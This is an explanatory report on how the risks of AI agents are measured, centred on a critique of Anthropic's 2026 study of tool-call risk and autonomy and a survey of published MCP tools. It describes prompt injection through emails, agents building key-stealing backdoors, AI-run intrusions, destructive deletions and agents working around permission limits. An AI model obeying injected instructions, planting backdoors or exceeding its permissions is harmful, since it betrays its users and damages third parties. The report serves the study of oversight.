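# How the risks of AI agents are assessed across uses, from email triage to cyber espionage

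## What makes one use of an agent more consequential than another

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. A chatbot can draft a reply to an email, but an agent with the right tool can also send it. People use agents for tasks with very different stakes. The same underlying model can sort an inbox, marking what looks urgent and filing the rest, or carry out parts of an intrusion into a company's network, running code on someone else's machines and copying out documents.

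The phrase "from email triage to cyber espionage" comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study published in February 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic used it to describe the range of contexts in which agents already work, and wrote that researchers know surprisingly little about how people use agents. It concluded that agents are at work in risky domains, but not yet at scale. Whether that is right depends partly on how many such uses there are and partly on what "risky" means, which has to be settled first.

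A tool call is one use of one tool by an agent, the smallest unit of action that providers can count. A deployment is one agent that one person or organisation uses for some purpose, together with its tools, permissions and oversight. An agent that edits files all day may make hundreds of calls and an agent that pays one invoice a week very few, but each counts as one deployment. A domain is the field of work, such as software, finance or medicine. A safeguard is a limit on an agent in use, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a human must approve certain steps.

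Autonomy is how far an agent acts without human direction or approval in a given deployment, and it is easily confused with capability or power. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision and grade it by the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They point out that an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised all day, so it has high autonomy even though it can do almost nothing. An agent with many tools has low autonomy if it keeps stopping to consult its user. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a similar distinction between an agent's autonomy, which depends on how it is configured, and what it can do, which depends on its tools. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something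 outside the agent.

### Four things that "risk" runs together

Someone who calls a deployment risky may be thinking of its domain, a particular action, the way harm would arise, or the people who would bear it. Quite often, a deployment is risky in some of these respects but not others.

Domain is the easiest factor to measure, so it is often used as a proxy for the others. Stein rates a tool's stakes by the occupation it supports, using a 0-to-100 ranking from the O\*NET database of how much that occupation's decisions matter. Some shortcut is unavoidable with 177,000 tools to classify. But this one can give the same rating to a tool that looks up a share price and a tool that places a trade, because both can support the same occupation. It also puts a widely used package for sending email and managing permissions in Google's office software in the high-stakes band. An email agent can therefore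 be at the harmless end of Anthropic's range and still count as high-stakes on Stein's.

Assessing the action itself gives a more direct measure of potential harm. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for an agent that operates a web browser, grades tasks and actions by the potential harm to the user or others and by how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome. Buying the wrong shoes is a nuisance, so OpenAI required safeguards before a purchase. It barred the agent from trading stocks altogether. This kind of grading depends heavily on reversibility, which is whether someone can undo an action's effect and how much effort or money that takes.

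An agent can cause harm through many actions that are each harmless alone. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate phones, calls this emergent misuse. Liking a post or reporting an account is innocuous once but harmful when an agent does it in bulk. Anyone scoring those tool calls one at a time would miss the harm.

How consequential a use is also depends on who gets hurt. A user whose agent orders the wrong dinner at least chose to use an agent, unlike a company whose network an agent breaks into. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* lists likelihood, scale, affected populations and duration among the factors to weigh, and it treats effects on communities and institutions separately from effects on a person's own decisions and freedoms. There is no obvious way to weigh one kind of effect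 against the other.

### Three ways harm arises

OpenAI found it useful to ask whether the user, the model or the website might be "misaligned". Harm can therefore arise in three ways. The agent may cause it by mistake. An outsider may hijack the agent, typically by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, so that it follows them as if its user had given them. Or the user may deliberately ask the agent to do harm. OpenAI illustrated a hijacking attempt with an email in a Gmail inbox whose subject line addressed the agent by name and whose text directed it to fill in a survey.

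OpenAI kept this division when it moved the same product to a newer model in May 2025, and *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) reports results under nearly identical headings, with 50 test cases for each. The categories overlap, though. Stein files hijacking under misuse because a malicious person is behind it, while OpenAI at one point calls it a kind of model mistake because the model should have ignored the instruction, and both descriptions are accurate. "Erring" is also broad, ranging from a typo to an agent that pursues something nobody asked for. Stein adds structural risks, which don't belong to any single deployment. For example, many banking agents might withdraw money at the same moment. Stein regards these risks as mostly theoretical so far.

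The three routes need to be kept apart because a safeguard that works against one may not work against another. Requiring an agent to ask its user before sending an email catches many errors and slows down a hijacker, but it doesn't stop a user who wants to send a fraudulent email, because that user gives the approval. OpenAI estimated in January 2025 that confirmations cut the risk from its agent's mistakes by roughly 90%. Against harmful requests, it had to rely instead on training the model to refuse, blocking certain websites, and reviewing accounts for abuse.

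### Harm from failure and harm from success

Assessments of email triage naturally focus on what happens if the agent fails, but in espionage the harm comes when the agent succeeds. Sun and colleagues define a user's goal as misuse if and only if the outcome of successfully executing it would violate a rule in a fixed set of laws and regulations, so under their definition an incompetent agent is fairly safe.

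This makes it awkward to rate consequences on a single scale. Anthropic had its model Claude score tool calls for risk from 1 to 10, where 1 meant no consequences "if something goes wrong" and 10 meant that the action could cause substantial harm. That wording suits an inbox agent but not an intrusion, which does the most harm when it goes as the operator intended. Claude evidently applied the instruction loosely, since it gave a fairly high average score to a group of actions that planted backdoors to steal access keys. A more reliable model also makes fewer filing errors but completes more break-ins, so better models don't make every deployment safer.

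From here on, this report defines consequence broadly, as how much harm follows, and to whom, if an agent errs, if an outsider hijacks it or if its user sets it to do harm. This definition puts email triage and cyber espionage on one scale, but it gives three answers for each deployment, so ranking two deployments means deciding how to weigh them. Uses at either end of the scale can also involve more than one of these sources of harm. An intruder's agent can err and wreck a system that its operator only meant to copy from, and a hijacked inbox agent fails its user while doing what the attacker wants.

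### Risk as three questions

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which draws mostly on nuclear power, proposes that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possibility is described by a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. For an inbox agent, one triplet might consist of the agent sending a salary list to the wrong person, the probability that it does so, and the resulting harm to the people on the list.

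Kaplan and Garrick distinguish risk from hazard. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. A domain label like "finance" or "security" is rather like "ocean" in that it identifies the source of danger but omits the agent's permissions and safeguards, which correspond to the boat. Kaplan and Garrick add that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes, but never zero.

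A common shorthand multiplies the parts together. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, from an engineering textbook, gives the expected damage of a single scenario as its probability times its consequences. For agents it helps to write the number of actions separately:

expected harm = *N* × *p* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of actions, *p* is the chance that one of them causes harm, and *h* is the size of that harm. If several kinds of harm are possible, the total is the sum of the results for each kind. The formula shows why a rare mishap can matter when *N* is large.

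Kaplan and Garrick call "probability times consequence" misleading, because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance whenever the products match. They preferred a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much. If there are several kinds of damage, such as lives and property, the curve becomes a surface. Paté-Cornell (2025) still describes risk by the distribution of outcomes. A single number hides tail risk, the part of total risk that comes from rare but very harmful events. Much of the disagreement about how worried to be about agents concerns the tail, so expected harm is best treated as a summary of the triplets, not a replacement for them.

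Kaplan and Garrick also point out that no list of scenarios is complete, so they add a category for "other". The main evidence about that category is that nothing in it has happened yet, which is weak evidence for a technology as young as agents. They also hold that risk is relative to what the observer knows. In their example, a man in Los Angeles would have called it perfectly safe to reach into his mailbox because he didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. A user who tells an agent to go through the morning's email may likewise think the task is safe because they don't know that one of the messages is dangerous.

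### One inbox agent, four permissions

An agent that handles one person's email could be allowed first to read messages, then also to label them, then to send them, and finally to delete them, all within the same domain.

An email agent that can only read messages may still overlook an urgent one or summarise it wrongly. Someone who hijacks the agent gains little if it has no other tool for passing information on; as Stein notes, an agent can act on malicious instructions only if it has tools to act with. But read-only access is enough for a spy who has stolen the password and uses the agent to read somebody else's mail, which requires no change to any record. The distinction between perception tools and action tools is therefore a good guide to the damage an agent can do by accident, but a poor guide to the risk when information is the target.

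Adding or removing a label on one email is easy to undo, but doing so across hundreds of emails can be hard to reverse. In early tests of Operator, before OpenAI added any safeguards, the agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks. OpenAI judged 8 of them easy to reverse within minutes and the other 5 irreversible to some degree or possibly severe. Two of those 5 were bulk removals of email labels, which are presumably hard to reverse because nobody remembers which messages had the label. The error rate is now of historical interest only, but an action that is trivial to undo once can still be difficult to undo in bulk.

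An agent that can send email can harm people other than its user. One of the same 5 errors was an email to the wrong recipient, and Anthropic uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Harm can now come by all three routes. The agent can misaddress a message, a hijacker can have it forward the contents of the inbox, and a dishonest user can use it for fraud.

Deleting email mostly harms the mailbox's owner, and how badly depends on which kind of deletion the agent may perform. Google lets software either move a message to the trash or delete it permanently at once. Google's reference page for permanent deletion warns that the operation "cannot be undone" and recommends the trash instead. A hijacker could use permanent deletion for sabotage, or a user could use it to get rid of evidence.

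These four steps have no fixed order of risk, and a single permission can combine several of them. Google sorts the permissions that outside software can request for Gmail into three tiers by how much user data they expose. Permission to read all messages is in the top tier, "restricted", and permission only to send is one tier lower. That ranking is reasonable for threats to privacy, but someone worried about fraud against third parties would reverse it. To label messages, software needs Google's "modify" permission, which also allows reading and sending, or the even broader permission for full access. Someone who wants an agent that only labels messages must therefore rely on its developer not to have given it a tool for sending.

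### Which evidence answers which question

A provider's traffic is the most direct source for *N* because it can show how often agents take various sorts of action, at least among that provider's customers. It shows much less about what happened afterwards. The tools that developers publish for agents, and surveys of the people who build agents, cover many companies and show what agents could do and what their builders say they are for, though a downloaded tool may never run. Case reports, whether of espionage or office accidents, establish that a scenario can happen and how much damage it did. They can't show what share of uses cause harm, because harmless uses go unreported. In controlled tests, the tester knows how many times the agent had the chance to do harm, and can estimate *p* for that agent, with those tools and safeguards, in that setting.

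## What a model provider's traffic shows about risk and domain

Other companies' software can send requests to Claude through Anthropic's public API. When an agent works this way, Anthropic's systems handle every tool call the model makes, regardless of who built the agent or what it is for. Anthropic used this traffic and records from Claude Code, its own coding agent, for its February 2026 study. The API traffic covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same piece of work. It can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but people use that product overwhelmingly for software development.

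Most of what follows is about the API half of the study, the source of the finding that agents work in risky domains but not yet at scale.

### From a tool call to a score

Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. It gave Claude each call with its context, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the conversation so far. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A call got a low autonomy score if the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions. Claude also estimated the domain, the task's complexity, whether a human was involved, whether the agent had any safeguards, and whether the action was reversible. It could decline to classify the call on any of these.

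Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters, averaged the two scores within each cluster, and dropped any cluster with too few distinct calls or too few customers.

Suppose an agent monitoring a company's inbox calls a tool to fetch new messages. Claude might rate that call 2 for risk, because fetching a message changes nothing, and 8 for autonomy, because nobody asked for that particular fetch. The call would join similar calls in a cluster about monitoring email, and the results would show only the cluster's averages.

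Anthropic's researchers could not read the customers' data themselves because of privacy constraints. They checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could, and put the prompts, definitions and validation details in a separate appendix. The post describes some of the errors they found but gives no error rates.

### Half the calls are in software

Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most. About half the calls came from outside software, though Claude may have been unable to classify some of those, so the title of The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is an overstatement.

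Anthropic found that 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 calls in the sample. Anthropic reports these shares separately, so it is unclear whether a human was in the loop for the irreversible actions. The 27% of calls that appeared to have no human involved could include all of those actions or none of them.

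Human involvement fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or autonomously finding zero-day exploits (ways to attack flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about). Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes less practical when there are many steps, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

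Anthropic listed ten clusters as examples of high average risk or high average autonomy. Eight of them are below, with their descriptions shortened.

| Cluster | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden backdoors that steal API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
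| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Red-team privilege escalation and credential theft | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders to participants | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Monitoring email and alerting people to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |

Agents that monitor email are almost as autonomous as agents that plant backdoors, so autonomy does very little to distinguish low-risk uses from high-risk ones. Agents that look up medical records mostly do what a person has just asked, and looking up a record changes nothing, but Claude scored their tool calls as much riskier than the email agents' because the information is sensitive.

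Some of the scores are odd. Claude scored cryptocurrency trading as less risky than deploying a bug fix, although OpenAI barred its browser agent from trading stocks. The trades may have been simulated or for tiny sums. The two clusters about stealing credentials are nearly three points apart. Claude may have scored the second lower because its calls mentioned red teams, who attack a system to test it. The averages alone don't show whether these explanations are right.

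In the Claude Code records, experienced users more often let the agent run without approving individual actions, but they also interrupted it more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run this way in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the change as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder played down the increase in interruptions, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by one turn in a thousand (the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Claude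 also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic regards this as a kind of oversight, but acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

### What a score of 2.2 means

Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for the levels of the scale and relied on the model's general judgment. Anthropic says this allows the scores to reflect considerations that the researchers hadn't anticipated. It acknowledges that, as a result, the scores are better for comparing actions with each other than for interpreting any one of them.

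*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) also uses a model to score autonomy, but more strictly. The model follows a written five-point scale from "Did Not Complete" to "Autonomous Completion" and is instructed not to mark an agent down for requesting essential information that it couldn't have known. Outsiders can check these scores against the written rule. But a written rule leaves out whatever its writers forgot, and Anthropic's choice seems reasonable for a first look at unfamiliar uses.

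Comparative scores can't fully support one of the study's main claims, that the vast majority of actions are low-risk, because that claim is about the absolute level of risk. A score of 1 has a fixed meaning (no consequences), but nobody has established how much worse a 3 is than a 1, or whether a 3 from one customer's traffic means the same as a 3 from another's.

Averaging makes this worse. A mean of 2.2 for cryptocurrency trading could come from thousands of calls that all scored about 2, or from a cluster in which 87% scored 1 and 13% scored 10, perhaps because most calls checked a price and a few moved a lot of money. The two cases carry very different tail risks. Averaging also treats the steps of the scale as equal in size, although the harm from a 10 could easily be a thousand times the harm from a 5. Anthropic concedes that its averages "can obscure deployments at the frontier",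 and it published the scatter of clusters partly for that reason. However, the scatter doesn't show the spread within each cluster, which is what matters here.

### The 0.8% that nobody can undo

People often disagree when they label reversibility, even though it seems a more objective property than risk. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through an open standard, the Model Context Protocol. Their draft labels differed from labels derived from the tools' built-in annotations for 118 of the 481 tools where they could compare the two, about a quarter. In experiments with files, databases and web browsers, they found that recovery depended on factors such as whether anything had saved the earlier state and what had changed since. A record of a tool call often won't include that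 information. For example, a call that overwrites a file looks the same whether or not there was a backup to restore it from.

Their preprint concerns tools, not the calls Anthropic sampled, so it gives no error rate for the 0.8%. It does give a reason to expect errors, and a figure this small is sensitive to them. If Claude was wrong about one in every hundred actions it considered reversible, the true share would be about 1.8%, more than double. Claude may also have erred in the other direction, since some of the emails and trades that looked final may never have been sent or executed. "A small percentage" is probably right, but the figure isn't reliable to a tenth of a percent.

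### Tests, rare customers and split-up work

Anthropic could not distinguish real use from simulations, so some of the activity in the riskiest clusters may have been simulated. It believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations, in which someone tests whether a model will do something harmful. It also couldn't determine whether the financial trades went through.

If Anthropic is right about this, the scores overstate the risk of real use, and there is less evidence that agents work in risky domains. The list would still include medical records and production software, but its most alarming item would probably be a safety test. A test isn't necessarily harmless, though. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude acting on real websites during evaluations and internal work. Someone who is actually stealing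 keys also has good reason to make the theft look like a test.

The treatment of rare uses creates the opposite problem. Anthropic excluded clusters with few customers, so, as it acknowledges in a footnote, its picture of risk and autonomy omits tasks that only a handful of customers perform. Such rules protect customers' privacy and do little damage for most purposes, such as studying how agents are used in sales. But serious misuse is likely to come from a few accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that overlaps with the study's, in areas from cyber operations to biological misuse. Anthropic stresses that these are notable and novel cases, not typical misuse, and a minimum number of customers would tend to filter out such cases. The study is therefore much better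 evidence about ordinary use than about rare harms, which need to be estimated from some other source.

The analysis is also limited because it looks at calls one at a time. Anthropic describes this as a simplifying assumption. Its customers build their agents in so many different ways that it would otherwise have had to guess at their designs. Claude had access to the conversation that led up to each call, so it could detect that an agent had just read a password file before sending a message. It didn't have access to what happened next, and it couldn't connect the call to other requests that belonged to the same work.

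How much this matters depends on how often harm is visible only in the wider setting. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports a safety audit of agents' complete records on benchmark tasks, which found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. A scan for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions, which were caught only by reading the whole record. Claude's scoring is much more sophisticated than a text scan, so its miss rate should be lower, but it had less than the whole record. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) tests agents on business tasks where the last action looks benign until someone reconstructs the state of the surrounding systems. The tasks were written to have that property, so they show that such cases are possible but not how common they are.

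Anthropic (2026), in a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an everyday example of the problem. A user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person. The user means the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes those that meet either. Each deletion is within the agent's permissions and matches a possible reading of the instruction, so someone scoring a single deletion would have little reason to object to it.

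### Calls, deployments and "scale"

The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Anthropic points out that this over-represents work such as software engineering, with its repeated file edits, compared with deployments that reach their goal in a few steps. If a typical coding deployment made ten times as many calls as a typical deployment elsewhere, software could account for half of all calls but only about 9% of deployments. The factor of ten is hypothetical, and the study gives no way to work out the real one, but coding agents do take many actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each user instruction set off around 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100.

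The right unit depends on the question. In an estimate of expected harm, *N* is a number of actions, so a sample of calls is appropriate. It is the wrong sample for finding out how many hospitals or banks use agents, and it probably makes agent use there look rarer than it is.

"Not yet at scale" is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic showed that risky calls are a small share of its API traffic, but it didn't say how large that traffic is. The share therefore can't be converted into a number of risky actions per day, and that number might be large. Anthropic itself notes that a single error can have significant consequences even where such actions are rare.

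The software half of the traffic includes actions with serious consequences, along with many edits that someone can reverse in seconds. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of reported failures with coding agents, found that 134 incidents, or 24.5%, involved destructive operations such as overwriting or deleting things the user needed. Because the study covers only failures, it doesn't show how often coding agents fail. The mix of software work is also changing. In the Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that operating software, which includes deployment, configuration and monitoring, grew from 14% of sessions in October 2025 to 21% in April 2026, while fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. A chart of domains wouldn't show this shift, which matters because a mistake in a live system usually affects more people than a mistake in a draft.

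### A human somewhere in the loop

The study's estimate that 73% of calls have a human in the loop is the easiest of its headline numbers to read too much into. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported a human who wasn't involved. A conversation can contain a person's words even though that person isn't directing the agent, for example when the agent is moderating their message. Claude seems especially likely to make this mistake with inbox agents, because nearly everything they read is a message from someone.

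Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. It applies this warning to the 80% figure when discussing direct human oversight, which is confusing because that figure also counts agents whose only safeguard is restricted permissions. The 73% figure is a tighter upper bound, but not a strict one, because a customer's employees may review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic can't observe. It seems likely that overcounting human involvement is more common than missing these later reviews, but the post gives no measurement of how often they are missed.

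Having a human in the loop may provide less oversight than it appears to. By default, Claude Code asks its users before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests and warns that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a randomised trial. In it, 50 professional analysts, all of whom would count as humans in the loop, carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned the agent to favour one option or another where the analysts had a choice to make, and the analysts went with the favoured option 86% of the time. Since that option was picked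 at random, they can't have been following the agent because it was right.

Time also limits how much of their agents' output people can review. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic uses agents far more heavily than most companies, so this is an extreme case for now.

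Anthropic takes the higher rate of interruptions among experienced Claude Code users as a sign that they are still paying attention. But it measured interruptions per turn, and some turns contain more actions than others. Anthropic later found that an instruction from someone it rated a novice at the task led to about 5 actions, compared with 12 for an expert. If users with long experience of Claude Code resemble those experts, they interrupt more often per turn but slightly less often per action. This is only a possibility, because expertise at a task is different from experience with a product, but it weakens the evidence that experienced users are still paying attention.

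An anonymous commenter on Hacker News made a different complaint about Anthropic's study, that its metrics ignore what the agent had authority to do. The commenter wrote that an agent that works for 45 minutes by making unauthorised calls "isn't more autonomous, it's more dangerous." This is a real gap, because two identical calls can differ in risk if one agent had permission and the other found a way round a restriction. Claude might have noticed the difference from the context and scored the calls accordingly, but the published averages wouldn't show it. Permission alone doesn't determine risk, though, as the agent that deleted too many emails shows.

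### Claude rating Claude

The model that scored the actions is from the same family as the models that took them. If Claude as an agent fails to recognise that an action is dangerous, Claude as a rater may well make the same mistake when it reads the record. The audit of benchmark records gives some reason to worry about this, because agents took 97% of the unsafe actions without acknowledging any risk. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026), which also uses language models to sort agents' behaviour into categories, cautions that the categories can inherit the model's blind spots and that people should treat them as hypotheses to review. Its results were fairly stable when other models did the sorting, though different companies' models could share a bias.

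Anthropic answers that it validated the classifications where possible and let Claude opt out of doubtful ones. There is also a strong practical reason to use a model, because people couldn't read a million tool calls without huge effort and a serious invasion of privacy. But no one else has checked the classifications. If a rival company's model, or human reviewers working with customers' consent, scored even a few thousand of the same calls, that would show how far the results depend on Claude.

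Anthropic also has an interest in finding that most use is low-risk, because it sells access to the agents it is assessing. The study warns against rules that would require human approval of every action. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic cited it in a submission to the standards institute, arguing that overly prescriptive approaches could slow the adoption of agents. None of this shows that the numbers are wrong. Anthropic published several unflattering facts, including the cluster of key-stealing backdoors, and most of the criticisms here start from limitations that it listed itself. But outsiders don't have the data to repeat the analysis.

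The study also covers only one provider, Anthropic. Agents built on other companies' models may do different work with different safeguards, and customers who want to do something Anthropic forbids have a reason to use those models instead.

### Since February

Anthropic wrote that it planned to extend the analysis over time. Its later publications cover related topics but do not repeat the risk scoring of API traffic. The June study of Claude Code examines who makes the decisions in a session. It leaves out non-interactive use, in which no person exchanges messages with the agent, and which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular measurements of how well people oversee agents and a plan to give independent evaluators access to the company's internal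 data. That would partly answer the objection about outside checks, but the proposal covers agents on Anthropic's own systems, while the February study covered its customers' agents.

There is no second measurement to compare with the first, so the share of risky calls could have moved either way. The indirect signs mostly point towards more consequential use. Claude Code sessions have shifted towards operating live systems. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, interactive agents inside Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. According to The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks*, attackers in most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September misuse report had AI carry out the work directly, where earlier they might have asked it for advice. But the risky share of API traffic could still have stayed the same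 or fallen if ordinary use grew faster. In February Anthropic expected uses at the extremes of risk and autonomy to become more common, but it has not yet published the figures that would test this.

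## What published tools, other companies' logs and surveys of builders show

Public directories of tools, other companies' logs and surveys of the people who build agents cover more than Anthropic's customers, but they give less direct evidence of what agents do. General surveys of businesses are less useful because, as Stein points out, they often don't distinguish the use of agents from the use of language models in general.

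### How Stein counted and sorted the tools

A developer who wants agents to work with a calendar can write an MCP server with one tool for listing events and another for creating them, then publish the code for anyone to install. Stein collected tools that developers had published this way between November 2024, when MCP came out, and February 2026. Most came from GitHub, where Stein looked for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star from a user. Others came from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Stein started with 73,338 candidates and removed duplicates, unstarred projects and things that weren't servers. That left 19,388 servers, which offered 177,436 tools.

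Claude then read each tool's description and labelled the tool as perception, reasoning or action. Action tools include those that edit files or run code, even if the code runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can't affect anything else), so they aren't necessarily dangerous.

Claude assigned each tool a domain by working down through O\*NET's list of 18,796 work tasks. It chose one of 12 broad categories, then one of roughly 33 narrower groups, then one of roughly 47 tasks within that group. O\*NET links its tasks to occupations, so this also matched each tool to an occupation.

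Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, which Stein used as a rough measure of use. Business management, finance and customer service together made up 18% of tools and 5% of server downloads. Healthcare made up about 1% of tools.

Stein had 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning check samples of 100 tools or servers each, without seeing Claude's answers. They agreed with Claude on 81% of the perception, reasoning and action labels and on 78% of the servers' domains. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.7 for the perception, reasoning and action labels but only 0.32 for domains. The 78% looks better than it is because most servers are for software, and two people who answered "software" every time would agree perfectly.

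The download figures have bigger problems. They come from NPM and PyPI, two registries from which programmers install software, and cover only about a fifth of the servers. They count installations, not whether an agent ever called the tools. Someone who sets up a fresh machine every day may download the same server each time, while a company that keeps its own copy adds little to the count. Just 13 servers account for 79% of the NPM downloads, and Stein warns that mislabelling a few popular servers could affect the results. Smithery counts uses as well as listings, and there the share for IT tools was 80% instead of 90%. Stein suggests that downloads may mostly indicate which tools developers are trying out, not which ones companies run every day.

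Private tools are missing altogether, and they probably include the most consequential ones. A bank, for example, has no reason to publish a server it builds for its own payment system.

### Rating a tool by somebody's job

Stein rated tools by occupation using 0-to-100 O\*NET scores. These scores come from a US survey in which workers rate how much their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's image, reputation or money. Stein treated scores below 50 as low-stakes, 50 to 75 as medium-stakes and above 75 as high-stakes.

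Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration, but finance was the exception. In a summary for the institute's website, Stein lists financial services agents, accountants and financial managers as high-stakes occupations with more action tools than expected from the overall pattern. Outside finance, Stein found relatively few servers from established companies that allowed high-stakes actions, though there were servers for managing medication, filing taxes, navigating drones and generating legal documents.

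Rating a tool by occupation can overstate or understate its stakes. Stein notes that tools for high-stakes occupations typically help with the less consequential parts of the job, so medical tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions. The ratings for those tools are too high. The rating can also be too low, since a systems administrator's job is medium-stakes but may include the ability to delete a company's live database. Some of Stein's example ratings seem wrong. A server for grading students in bulk is rated low-stakes and one for building websites medium-stakes, but many students would reverse those ratings.

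Another weakness is how tools are matched to occupations. Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed on fewer than 70% of assignments at the lower levels of the task list, so Stein reports domains only at the top level. But the stakes scores are for individual occupations, and matching a tool to an occupation depends on those less reliable lower levels.

Stein also calls the absolute values of the stakes scores "meaningless and imprecise" and leaves them off the chart. The cut-offs at 50 and 75 are absolute values too, so a tool just above a cut-off may not differ in any important way from one just below it. The "overall pattern" that makes finance an exception is a curve that explains about 3% of the variation between occupations, so almost any occupation will be some distance from it. It is safer to say that developers have published many tools for taking financial actions than that finance is an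 exception.

### The shift from reading to acting

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes most of this to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server.

Part of the increase could come from how Stein converted server downloads into tool uses. The registries record only installations of servers, so Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Installing a browser server with 20 tools, for clicking, typing, scrolling and so on, adds 20 to the total, while installing a server with a single search tool adds 1. Browser servers tend to have many separate tools, so their growing popularity would raise the action share more than it would if each installation counted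 once.

The total matters more than the share for estimating how many consequential actions there are. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, a 175-fold increase. Even if the action share had stayed at 27%, far more people would have been installing action tools by the end of the period. Anthropic's study gives shares but doesn't disclose the total.

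General-purpose tools also make it harder to say what agents are for. An agent can use the same browser tool to book a restaurant or to empty a savings account. Over the whole period, general-purpose tools made up 45% of downloads and tools for software and IT made up 94%, both counted by tool. At least four-fifths of the general-purpose downloads must therefore be in the software category, whatever people used them for. Stein acknowledges that the method can't meaningfully classify actions that agents take with such tools. The method would have helped little with the cyber espionage reported in 2025, in which, Stein notes, attackers exploited general-purpose tools for running code. A narrow tool, such as one for guessing passwords, would be much easier to spot.

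Logs from the AI search company Perplexity give some idea of what people do with a general-purpose browser agent. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, between July and October 2025. They counted a request as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email client. Requests that led only to a web search didn't count. They then had a model classify every agentic request from 100,000 of the agent's users.

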